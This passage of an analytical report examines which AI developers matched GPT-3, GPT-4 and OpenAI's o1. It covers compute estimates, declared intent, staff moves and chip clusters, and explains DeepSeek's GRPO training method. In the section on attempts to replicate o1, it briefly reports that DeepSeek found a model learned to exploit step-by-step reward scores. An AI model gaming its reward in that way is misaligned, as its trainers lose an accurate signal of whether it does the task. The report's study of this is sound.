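Cottier counted OPT-175B as a successful replication because it narrowly passed his 2% test. After he published the study in December 2022, readers objected that people who had used the model found it much worse than GPT-3. One reader reported complaints that it was worse than GPT-NeoX-20B, which has about a ninth as many parameters. In January 2023 Cottier added a correction stating that OPT-175B and BLOOM were both very likely significantly weaker than GPT-3 overall. He did not have time to revise the rest of the study, so his main tables still credit Meta with a replication.

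The test had two weaknesses. Cottier chose the 2% limit partly because Meta had described OPT-175B as comparable to GPT-3 and the two models' results differed by about that much, so he fitted the test to the model it was meant to judge. An average can also hide large differences on individual benchmarks. A model that equalled GPT-3 on 12 benchmarks and scored 14 percentage points lower on the other two would be only 2 points behind on average.

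The version of GPT-3 available through OpenAI's API in 2022 was better than the one in the 2020 paper, so some users may have been comparing OPT-175B with the stronger version. Cottier thought this mattered little, because Meta's main comparison used the original results where they existed. That is a good answer about the benchmarks, but it leaves open which version the disappointed users had in mind.

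According to Rethink Priorities, about 14 outside specialists in AI governance read the summaries before publication and commented on points they doubted or thought wrong. Cottier's manager read everything, but he was not an expert on the subject and did not check the reasoning thoroughly. A colleague examined parts of it in more detail. The review did not lead Cottier to reclassify OPT-175B. The evidence it lacked came from people who used the models, and much of it appeared while Cottier was revising the text. He later wrote that he had paid less attention to new evidence during those months.

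### Gopher and the year of silence

Gopher's completion date, December 2020, is unusually well supported because DeepMind also reported that training took 920 hours in November and December. But it published both facts only when it announced Gopher a year later. Anyone studying the record in between would have missed Gopher, the first follower, and named HyperCLOVA instead, which came 12 months after GPT-3.

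Several other developers kept their GPT-3-like models secret for shorter periods. By 1 September 2021 developers had probably finished at least five such models, but only two, HyperCLOVA and Jurassic-1-Jumbo, were public. An observer scoring signals on that day would have recorded DeepMind, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Inspur as organisations that had not followed GPT-3, and would have counted any signal that pointed to them as a false alarm. Cottier's cut-off of 1 September 2022 creates the same problem for models that were finished by then but still secret.

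Publication lag affects the original developer as well. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before the paper. DeepMind's delay in catching up therefore depends on the dates chosen:

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 published | Gopher finished | 7 months |
| GPT-3 finished | Gopher finished | 14 months |
| GPT-3 published | Gopher published | 19 months |

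DeepMind produced a model seven months after the paper, but 14 months is a better measure of how far it was behind OpenAI. The gap visible to the public was 19 months. A comparison between followers should use the same pair of dates for all of them, but this is often impossible because so many completion dates are estimates.

Cottier allowed three months of the publication lag for evaluating a model and writing the paper. He treated the rest as avoidable delay, which came to four months for GPT-3 and nine for Gopher. The three-month allowance may be slightly too short, since Meta took about four months to publish OPT-175B even though it wanted other researchers to have the model.

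Information about secret projects occasionally leaks. In February 2020, 11 months before OpenAI announced DALL-E, *MIT Technology Review* described an unannounced OpenAI system trained on images and text, apparently DALL-E or a forerunner. People at leading laboratories also told Cottier that news of unpublished models sometimes reaches their competitors. He has no record of those conversations, and outsiders could not have used such news anyway.

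### Models that nobody published

Some models may never appear in any record, but being able to build a model is weak evidence that an organisation has done so. The reader who guessed that Anthropic had matched GPT-3 by mid-2021 reasoned that the company employed people who had built the original and would have needed about six months. This guess is plausible, but it is based on who worked there rather than on any test of a model. The same reader thought Redwood Research, a small AI safety organisation, could probably reproduce GPT-3 if it needed to, but said it had not even reproduced GPT-2.

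State projects are even harder to assess. Cottier thought it plausible that intelligence services had secretly developed GPT-3-like models, but he knew of none and did not try to estimate how likely this was. His finding that no government laboratory working alone had matched GPT-3 therefore applies only to publicly known models.

He also considered whether another laboratory had been about to publish a similar model when GPT-3 appeared, but held it back to do something more original. He thought this less than 50% likely, because he expected such a laboratory to publish within six months and none did. Gopher weakens this argument, because DeepMind kept the finished model private for a year.

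It is safest to enter such cases as possible followers and calculate each score with and without them. Leaving them out assumes that they do not exist, which nobody has established.

### Two other records

Ding and Xiao's 2023 survey covers 26 large models developed in China, including models that generate images and video, so its subject matter is wider than Cottier's. Their draft gave him information that a search of English-language papers might have missed. They pointed out how little text Huawei and its partners had used to train PanGu-alpha, and their work was his source for the government-sponsored Peng Cheng Laboratory's support of Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan. But the 26 models are a sample, so a Chinese model's absence from the survey doesn't prove that it didn't exist. The survey also doesn't cover developers outside China, such as Naver or Yandex.

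Epoch AI still maintains and extends the kind of table Cottier started from. It lists a model as notable if, for example, it improved on the best result for a recognised benchmark, attracted many citations, has historical importance or is widely used. These criteria favour successes. They may exclude a mediocre model from a company that tried to match a leading system, but a study of signals needs such cases.

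Epoch also labels how uncertain its figures are. "Confident" means accurate to within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 30. These ranges are wider than Cottier's usual factor of two, and a wider range would have suited the HyperCLOVA estimate better. Epoch leaves the compute figure blank when a developer discloses too little for even a speculative estimate. Repeating Cottier's first step on the current database would exclude these models, some of which are among the most advanced.

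### A protocol for recording signals

An observer could avoid many of these problems by starting before the followers finish:

1. **Archive the signal with its date.** Save a copy of the announcement, paper or purchase on the day it is found, with the date it became public and the exact promise. Include the local press, where some of the Korean plans appeared.
2. **Fix the outcome test first.** State which version of the original system counts, which benchmarks or how much compute a follower must reach, and by when. If the estimates conflict, report the result under each.
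3. **Record failures.** Keep projects that fell short, missed their deadline or went quiet, and check them again at least a year after the deadline, since a finished model can stay secret that long. Add corrections with a date and leave the original entry visible.

Applied to two of the Korean plans, with Cottier's compute threshold as the test, the entries might look like this:

| | Naver | SK Telecom |
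|---|---|---|
| Signal | October 2020: new supercomputer, to be used for models that surpass GPT-3 | Plan for a model with 150 billion parameters by the end of 2021 |
| Test | At least 10²³ FLOP | At least 10²³ FLOP |
| First result | May 2021: 204 billion parameters | September 2021: 1.2 billion parameters |
| Estimated compute | 5.4 × 10²² to 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP | Unknown |
| Status | Passes on the higher estimate, fails on the lower | No comparable system known; check again at the end of 2022 |

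## Who matched GPT-4 after its methods were withheld

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. It scored 86.4% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, while the highest-scoring general language model from another developer got 70.7%. The GPT-3 paper had given that model's size, training data and settings. OpenAI published almost none of this for GPT-4, so an organisation trying to match it had to work out the methods for itself or hire people who knew them.

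### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size and architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*, that the main reason was competition, because OpenAI did not want commercial rivals to replicate GPT-4 quickly. He expected safety to become an important reason for secrecy as models grew more capable.

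What OpenAI did disclose was mostly familiar. GPT-4 used the transformer, the standard design for language models, and learned to predict the next token from public and licensed data. OpenAI then adjusted it using people's ratings of its answers. The most useful information for a rival was probably about scaling. OpenAI had fitted the formula

L(C) = a · C^b + c

to small models. L and C are again the loss and the training compute, and c is the loss that no amount of compute removes. Using models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately. Rivals could take this as evidence that scaling laws still held at that size.

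The published graph sets GPT-4's compute at 1, so it doesn't show the actual amount. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) made an early attempt to infer the model's size by assuming that GPT-4 followed scaling laws published in 2020. The result implied far more training text than any developer had then reported using. Based on the likely hardware and length of training, Epoch AI now estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 67 times GPT-3's. It labels the estimate "low-precision".

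### Who had matched it by the end of 2024

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. On 31 December 2024, *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024* (Willison, 2024) counted 18 organisations with a model ranked above the original GPT-4 on the site. Willison had found none outside OpenAI a year earlier.

OpenAI is one of the 18, which leaves 17. Two of these, Princeton University and the start-up NexusFlow, had adapted other developers' models, so they do not count as followers here. The remaining 15 form the best available list, though some offered adapted models alongside their own.

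Selecting developers by training compute gives a different list. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly half of GPT-4's estimated total. They came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic built 19 of them. Ten developers other than OpenAI had reached this level by the end of 2024, and Huawei followed in 2025.

| Developer | First model at 10²⁵ FLOP | Highest estimate by end of 2024 (FLOP) | Ranked above GPT-4 |
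|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | November 2023 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | Not listed |
| Google | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Zhipu AI | January 2024 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Mistral | February 2024 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Anthropic | March 2024 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| NVIDIA | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| xAI | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Aramco | 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Not listed |
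| ByteDance | 2024 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Not listed |
| Alibaba, Amazon, AI21 Labs, Cohere, DeepSeek, Reka AI, Tencent, 01 AI | None identified | Below 10²⁵ or unknown | Yes |

Only seven developers pass both tests. The eight in the last row show how much weaker compute had become as a measure of performance. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, for example, used 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little over a third of GPT-4's estimated total. Developers had learned to get better performance from the same amount of compute, so a threshold based on GPT-4's compute excluded half of the developers whose models people preferred.

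The compute figures are also not fully independent of benchmark scores. Where a developer disclosed too little, Epoch AI estimated compute from those scores, as it did for Anthropic's models and Zhipu AI's largest. When tested on models whose compute was known, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI also found another 22 models that might have passed the threshold.

Chatbot Arena ranks only the models it tests, and its voters may prefer an answer for its style, so Inflection's absence from the list is weak evidence that its model was worse.

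The date of the first match also depends on the test. Inflection reached 10²⁵ FLOP eight months after GPT-4's release. Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra on 6 December 2023, according to the public table *Compute-intensive models*. On Willison's test, the first match was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, eleven months after GPT-4. OpenAI's technical lead was longer than that, because its staff had spent about six months refining GPT-4 after the main training run, as they told Kahn.

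### Did secrecy narrow the field?

Judging by the number of followers, there is no sign that withholding GPT-4's methods held other developers back. Ten developers had matched GPT-3 by Cottier's compute test within 27 months of its publication, and ten reached Epoch AI's threshold within 22 months of GPT-4's release. The two thresholds are similarly generous, at about a third of GPT-3's compute and about half of GPT-4's.

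Much else had changed between the two releases. ChatGPT had shown investors that language models could sell, newer chips were faster, and Meta had made strong models available for others to study. Customers could also query GPT-4. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes this kind of controlled access as a way to limit misuse, but that access still let rivals compare their models' answers with GPT-4's. If OpenAI had fully disclosed its methods, even more organisations might have matched GPT-4, or the same ones might have done so a few months sooner. Cottier's work on GPT-3 suggests the difference would have been modest for large laboratories, which gained little from published settings and code.

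Secrecy was one of several reasons to expect a small field. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, because training costs a great deal and serving each extra customer costs little. They expected intense competition among models behind the frontier. Willison's count fits the second expectation and doesn't contradict the first, because by the end of 2024 the original GPT-4 had fallen to about 70th place in the ranking, and matching it no longer put an organisation at the frontier.

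### Who had said they would do it

This section tests declared intent again. An organisation qualifies if a named leader said on the record, between GPT-4's release and the end of 2023, that it was building a model to match or exceed GPT-4 or was competing directly with OpenAI. Four organisations qualify.

| Organisation | Statement in 2023 | Result by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | June: Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said its next model, Gemini, would be more capable than the system behind ChatGPT | Matched GPT-4 in February 2024 |
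| xAI | 14 July: Elon Musk said his new company was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI | Matched it in August 2024 with Grok-2 |
| Inflection | September: Mustafa Suleyman, its chief executive, discussed training models far larger than GPT-4 | Reached about half of GPT-4's compute; not in the ranking |
| Mistral | December: its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, promised an open model at GPT-4's level in 2024 | Matched it in July 2024 with Mistral Large 2 |

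Musk's statement, which McBride and Metz (2023) reported in *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’*, is the vaguest of the four because Musk named a competitor but no level of performance. A rule that required a comparison with GPT-4 would exclude xAI.

The scores depend on the outcome test:

| Test | Followers | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked above GPT-4 | 15 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
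| At least 10²⁵ FLOP | 10 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| At least GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 7 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 7 (43%) |

The list has four organisations, so each one changes precision by 25 percentage points. As with GPT-3, it probably also omits some Chinese declarations and some forgotten promises.

Newspapers reported similar plans at three more companies, relying on a leaked fundraising document for Anthropic and on unnamed sources for Meta and Amazon. All three later appeared in Willison's ranking. Counting them raises precision to 6 of 7 and recall to 6 of 15, so in this case reports of private plans were at least as useful as public promises.

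Aleph Alpha and Adept, a European and an American start-up often mentioned as contenders at the time, made no known statement that meets the rule. Adept's founders joined Amazon in June 2024, and by the end of that year Aleph Alpha had turned from building large general models to helping customers use AI. Counting both as declared contenders would make precision 6 of 9.

The date of the assessment also matters. xAI released its first model, Grok-1, in November 2023. The company acknowledged that models trained with much more data and compute, such as GPT-4, did better, and Fortune (2023) reported the shortfall. Anyone who assessed Musk's declaration that December would have judged it a failure eight months too early.

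At the time, Vipra and Korinek tabulated the big technology companies that had invested in leading language-model laboratories. They listed the laboratories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection, Hugging Face and Cohere, plus Google DeepMind, which Google owned outright. Three of the five besides OpenAI later ranked above GPT-4, which gives the list a precision of 60%, although it was not meant as a forecast. Declared intent had a precision of 75%, only slightly better than picking well-known laboratories, and the difference could easily be chance.

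### People who had left leading laboratories

People who developed a model can still change jobs when its methods are withheld. Former OpenAI staff had founded Anthropic. Mistral's founders came from DeepMind and Meta, and Inflection's chief executive had co-founded DeepMind. xAI had 12 early staff, including Musk, and most of them had worked at Google or DeepMind. According to The Decoder, members of the xAI team had contributed to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

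Adept also fits the pattern, since its founders had worked at OpenAI and Google. Three of these five start-ups ranked above GPT-4 by the end of 2024, which gives the pattern a precision of 60% and a recall of 20%. Cohere and Reka AI had founders with similar backgrounds and also succeeded, but adding them without also looking for failures would bias the result. Character.AI, whose founders had left Google, is one such failure. Including all three gives a precision of 63% (5 of 8) and a recall of 33% (5 of 15).

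This signal is available long before a model is released. xAI's team was public in July 2023, 13 months before Grok-2, and Anthropic's founders had been known since 2021. The signal is most useful for new companies, which have no earlier models to judge. It identifies few established companies and probably works less well for Chinese developers, whose staff had mostly trained elsewhere.

It is hard to tell what the recruits contributed. They may have brought knowledge of GPT-4's unpublished methods, the skill to keep a large training run going, or only a reputation that attracted investors. Inflection had the reputation and the skill, and trained a very large model, but it lacked something else.

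### Chips, and the example of Colossus

The calculation for Naver's supercomputer also works for chip purchases after GPT-4:

time = C ÷ (n · s · u)

Here n is the number of chips, s the peak speed of each and u, as before, the share of that speed a developer achieves. NVIDIA's H100, the leading chip of 2023, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly three times as many as the older A100. With u at 40%, a run of GPT-4's estimated size takes:

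| Cluster | Chips | Time for 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's purchase in early 2023, if A100s | 10,000 | 195 days |
| The same purchase, if H100s | 10,000 | 61 days |
| Inflection's plan of June 2023 | 22,000 H100s | 28 days |
| Colossus, first phase | 100,000 H100s | 6 days |

The first purchase is uncertain, because Wccftech's *Meet Grok* reported only that xAI had "apparently" used around 10,000 NVIDIA chips bought in the first half of 2023. The calculation still shows that xAI was within reach of GPT-4's scale when it announced itself that July, but the time needed ranges from two months to more than six, depending on a detail the report left out.

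Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, is the best-known chip cluster of the period. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) estimates that by March 2025 it had 200,000 chips, had cost $7 billion in hardware and drew as much power as 250,000 households. However, it came too late to signal that xAI would match GPT-4. The company announced its plans for the site in June 2024, two months before Grok-2, and trained Grok-2 on Oracle's cloud.

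Colossus did predict xAI's next model, Grok-3, which xAI trained there and released in February 2025, eight months after announcing the site. Epoch AI estimates Grok-3's compute at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 22 times GPT-4's. An observer who saw 100,000 chips going into one building could reasonably have concluded that xAI meant to overtake the leaders, since matching a 2023 model would have taken far fewer.

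Most clusters attract far less attention. Pilz and colleagues collected company announcements, supercomputer rankings and news reports, and estimate that their data capture only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Coverage varies greatly by company. The data include about 43% of the H100s that Meta reportedly owned, about 5% of Google's and none of Amazon's or Apple's, as well as fewer than 4% of the chips that Google designs for itself. Companies that sell chips like to publicise large installations, while those that use their own have less reason to.

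Pilz and colleagues also checked the 25 largest known training runs against their records. OpenAI was responsible for four. For the 21 runs by other developers, the results were:

| Record of the cluster | Training runs |
|---|---|
| Known from other sources, and confirmed or presumed to be the one used | 5 |
| A plausible match, but unconfirmed | 3 |
| Known only from reports of the training run itself | 3 |
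| None | 10 |

Clusters that become known only through the finished model can't help with a forecast. Excluding them leaves between 5 and 8 of the 21 runs, so an observer relying on public records of clusters would have had a recall of 24% to 38% at best. Three of the five clearest cases were Meta's. The records contain no matching cluster for any of Anthropic's three models, although Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A company that rents its chips can be one of the largest users and still be almost absent from such records.

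Precision is no better, as only half of the eight companies that Pilz and colleagues list as publicly estimated to hold very large numbers of chips at the end of 2024 had models above GPT-4 in the ranking. Google, Meta, Amazon and Tencent did, but Microsoft, Apple, ByteDance and CoreWeave did not. CoreWeave rents its chips to others, and Microsoft could use OpenAI's models. Apple reportedly had 180,000 H100s and still offered AI features that Willison called a pale imitation of what a leading model could do.

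### Why xAI delivered and Inflection did not

In the summer of 2023, Inflection looked more likely than xAI to match GPT-4. It had experienced founders, had raised $1.3 billion and planned a cluster more than twice the size of xAI's reported purchase. Suleyman had claimed in May that Inflection ran one of the largest and best-performing models in the world, though *Inflection AI, Startup From Ex-DeepMind Leaders, Launches Pi* notes that he gave no specifics. Judging by declared intent, staff and chips, both companies looked likely to match GPT-4.

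In March 2024 Suleyman and most of his staff left for Microsoft, and Inflection stopped competing to build the largest models. Its chatbot, Pi, was free, and the company had declined to say how or when it would start charging. xAI had no large business either, but Musk could keep raising money, and within months xAI was building Colossus.

The clearest difference between the organisations that matched GPT-4 and those that dropped out was whether they could pay for the next, larger training run. Google, Meta and Amazon had profits from other businesses, and Anthropic and Mistral kept finding investors. When Adept's founders left, the company said that continuing with its own large models would have meant devoting much of its attention to fundraising.

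This explanation relies on hindsight, and the amount of money each organisation had does not support it on its own, because Mistral matched GPT-4 with far less than the largest companies had. Rich investors were not enough either, since Microsoft and NVIDIA had backed Inflection. A second funding round or a second, larger cluster would have been a better sign than a first one, but an observer would have had to wait for it. Inflection announced its $1.3 billion in funding less than nine months before its founders left.

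## Who matched OpenAI's o1, and whether DeepSeek could have been foreseen

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its o1 model, on 12 September 2024. Matching GPT-4 had taken a very large training run, but the main advance in o1 came from a further stage of training, which was fairly cheap for a laboratory that already had a strong language model. Ten weeks later DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company set up by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, showed a model of the same kind. In January 2025 it released another, R1, which roughly equalled o1.

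### What was new in o1, and what OpenAI hid

Earlier language models usually started answering at once, whereas o1 first writes a long "chain of thought" in which it works through the problem, corrects mistakes and tries another approach when one fails. OpenAI trained it to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely.

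OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) includes two graphs showing that o1's accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each answer. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems. o1-preview solved 44.6%, and the full o1, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved 74.4%.

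OpenAI did not publish o1's size, training data or training algorithm. It also hid the raw chain of thought and showed users a summary written by a model. Its reasons included user experience, competitive advantage and a wish to monitor the unaltered reasoning for signs of problems such as manipulation. The announcement included a few complete chains of thought, so rivals knew that the method worked and what the reasoning looked like, but not how to train a model to produce it.

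Some of them may have started before the launch. *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024) mentions earlier rumours of the project under the codename "strawberry".

### Who followed, and how soon

Four developers soon had well-known models of this type. The scores below are mostly the developers' own.

| Model | Developer | Made public | Days after o1-preview | AIME 2024 |
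|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 69 | 52.5% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 28 November 2024 | 77 | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 98 | 73.3% (January version) |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 79.8% |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 77.5% |

All four matched o1-preview on this exam by late January. Only DeepSeek and Moonshot matched the 74.4% that OpenAI had reported for the full o1. Google missed it by about one percentage point, which is less than the 3.3 points each of the exam's 30 problems is worth.

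The result reverses on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Google's January model scored 74.2%, above o1-preview's 73.3%, while R1 scored 71.5% and QwQ 54.5%. If GPQA had been the test, Google would have counted as a follower and DeepSeek would have narrowly missed.

The supplement to the version of DeepSeek's paper in the journal *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, compares R1 with the version of o1 that OpenAI released on 17 December 2024:

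| Benchmark | What it tests | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 91.8 | 90.8 |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 47.0 | 30.1 |
| DROP | Reading and reasoning | 90.2 | 92.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 63.4 | 65.9 |
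| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 2061 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Aider | Editing code | 61.7 | 53.3 |

R1 and o1 each lead on five of ten benchmarks. The newsletter article *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* counts 11, with R1 ahead on 5, because DeepSeek's table lists Codeforces twice, as a rating and as a percentile. Most of the gaps are small, but o1 was clearly better on SimpleQA and Aider.

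DeepSeek copied o1's scores from OpenAI's published results because its researchers found the API hard to reach from mainland China, so the two columns may reflect different test conditions. Chatbot Arena provides some independent support. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in rankings adjusted for answer style. DeepSeek therefore had a system comparable to o1 on most tests about four months after o1-preview and five weeks after the version of o1 in the table.

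### The method DeepSeek had already published

DeepSeek trained R1 with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which it had described in its DeepSeekMath paper in February 2024, seven months before o1. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer gets a reward rᵢ. The algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group)

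Suppose the model writes 16 answers, of which 4 are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets a value of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. GRPO uses less memory and computing than the usual alternative, which needs a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate how well an answer will turn out.

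Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, first applied this to a large language model without showing it any worked examples of reasoning. The rewards depended only on whether the final answer was right and whether the model had used the required format. This version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024. Its answers became much longer, but they were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For R1, the team added examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training. These changes raised the AIME score only slightly, to 79.8%, but made the model much better at following instructions.

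DeepSeekMath was written mostly by people who later became core contributors to R1. The paper described the algorithm and showed that it improved a small model's mathematics, but not that it could produce long reasoning like o1's.

### What else was public

The method needed a strong base model. In DeepSeek's early trials, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on the AIME, even as their answers grew longer. Models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters made clear gains. The 230-billion-parameter model was DeepSeek-V2, which DeepSeek released in May 2024, so by then the company had published both the training algorithm and a model large enough to benefit from it.

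Its chips were also known. The Chinese business publication 36Kr reported in May 2023 that High-Flyer was one of at most five companies in China with more than 10,000 advanced chips, and a paper from DeepSeek in August 2024 described a cluster of 10,000 A100s. V3, the base model for R1, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about

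6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A cluster of 10,000 A100s running at 40% of peak speed could do this in about a month. DeepSeek used newer chips, but the cluster it had already disclosed would have been enough.

The extra training was much smaller. R1-Zero and R1 together took under 12 days on 512 of NVIDIA's H800 chips. Including the preparation of training examples, DeepSeek counted 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. This widely quoted figure excludes failed experiments, salaries and the base model, which cost around $6 million according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Still, the small amount of extra training shows how quickly a laboratory with a good base model could follow o1, and how little of that work outsiders could have seen.

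In a July 2024 interview with 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also said the company was betting on mathematics and code, among other directions. He said that, like the board game Go, they are closed systems in which answers can be checked, and that a model might reach high intelligence in them by learning from itself. This is close to a description of R1-Zero, and he gave it two months before OpenAI announced o1.

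| Signal | Public since | Time before R1-Lite-Preview |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 advanced chips | May 2023 | 18 months |
| DeepSeekMath and GRPO | February 2024 | 9 months |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 6 months |
| Liang's remarks on mathematics and code | July 2024 | 4 months |

### Who noticed DeepSeek, and who was surprised

Some specialists had recognised DeepSeek as a serious laboratory before o1 was released. The introduction to Liang's July interview reported that the chief analyst of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, thought the V2 paper might be the best of the year. It also quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who expected Chinese models to become serious competitors, like Chinese drones and electric cars. Neither is known to have predicted that DeepSeek would be among the first to match a new kind of model from OpenAI.

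Others expected a much longer delay. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, put the United States two or three years ahead of China in AI. R1 also surprised investors. NVIDIA lost almost $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025, a week after R1 appeared. By then R1-Lite-Preview had been public for two months and V3's training cost for one month, so the fall is better evidence that few investors were following DeepSeek than that R1 was hard to predict.

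### How many others had a similar record?

DeepSeek's signals look convincing in hindsight, but other laboratories had published similar work. The 15 developers besides OpenAI that had beaten the original GPT-4 by the end of 2024 are a convenient list of candidates for matching o1. At least six of them had published a language model specialised for mathematics before o1-preview: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral, NVIDIA and Zhipu AI.

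Alibaba, DeepSeek and Google each showed a model that matched o1-preview on AIME 2024 by the end of January 2025. Mistral and NVIDIA did not. Zhipu AI claimed that the reasoning model it released on 31 December 2024 was about as good as o1-preview.

The signal's precision is therefore 50% (3 of 6), against a base rate of 20% (3 of 15). If Zhipu AI counts, precision is 67% (4 of 6) and the base rate is 27% (4 of 15). None of the other nine developers on the list had shown such a model by then, so recall within the list is 100%. Including Moonshot, which was not on the list, lowers recall to 75%, or 80% if Zhipu AI counts.

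This signal did better than most of those for GPT-3 and GPT-4, but the choice of mathematics as the relevant field benefits from hindsight, and so does a list of candidates compiled in December 2024. The result also depends on the deadline, because Anthropic and xAI released reasoning models in February 2025 and Mistral did so in June. Experience with mathematics was therefore a better guide to which organisations would follow early than to which would follow at all.

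An observer in September 2024 could therefore have put DeepSeek on a list of about six likely early followers. The public record gave little reason to rank it above Google or Alibaba, which had more chips. DeepSeek later stood out mainly because it released R1's weights and explained how it trained the model.

### Groups that announced a replication

The best-known declared attempt to copy o1 came from a team led by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes their work up to 8 October, less than four weeks after o1-preview's release. The team said they did not expect to match o1 and wanted to document the attempt so that others could avoid their mistakes. Two small models trained on 327 examples that included wrong turns and corrections scored about 8 percentage points higher on MATH-500 than they did after ordinary training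 on correct solutions.

Some groups trying to match o1 began by searching through trees of possible steps and using a separate model to score each step. DeepSeek tried versions of both ideas while developing R1 and gave them up. The search became unmanageable because a text can continue in so many ways, and its researchers found that a model learned to exploit the step-by-step scores. Because OpenAI kept its methods secret, some of the other groups may have lost time guessing at methods more complicated than they needed.

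In Part 2 of the project, the team took a shortcut. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *O1 Replication Journey*, trained one of Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter models on tens of thousands of solutions distilled from OpenAI's o1 models. By 22 November they had these results:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 of 30 | 85.5% |
| Distilled model | 13 of 30 | 87.2% |
| o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller version | 21 of 30 | 90.0% |

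The title claims a win over o1-preview, but the margin on the AIME was one problem. After the team trained a related model for general use, its open-ended answers were rated higher than before, but its score on one test of Chinese factual knowledge fell from 69% to 63%. The team does not count as a follower here because it used Alibaba's weights and OpenAI's outputs. It did show that a university group could get close to o1-preview in mathematics within ten weeks.

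Days after DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025, Hugging Face announced Open-R1, a project to recreate the training data and full training code that DeepSeek had not released. By May, the project had published large sets of worked solutions and a 7-billion-parameter model that performed about as well as the model of the same size that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. This completed the first step of its plan. The later steps, which involved repeating the reinforcement learning, were harder, and the project has no known model that matches R1.

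Neither declared replication produced a comparable system from scratch, and none of the four developers that matched o1-preview is known to have said publicly beforehand that it would. Declared intent therefore has zero precision and zero recall in this case, although statements in the Chinese press could change that. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported in October 2024 that Google was working on a model like o1, which gave about 11 weeks' notice. The other models followed o1 so quickly that companies had hardly any opportunity to announce a plan before finishing them.

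### Did DeepSeek learn from OpenAI's outputs?

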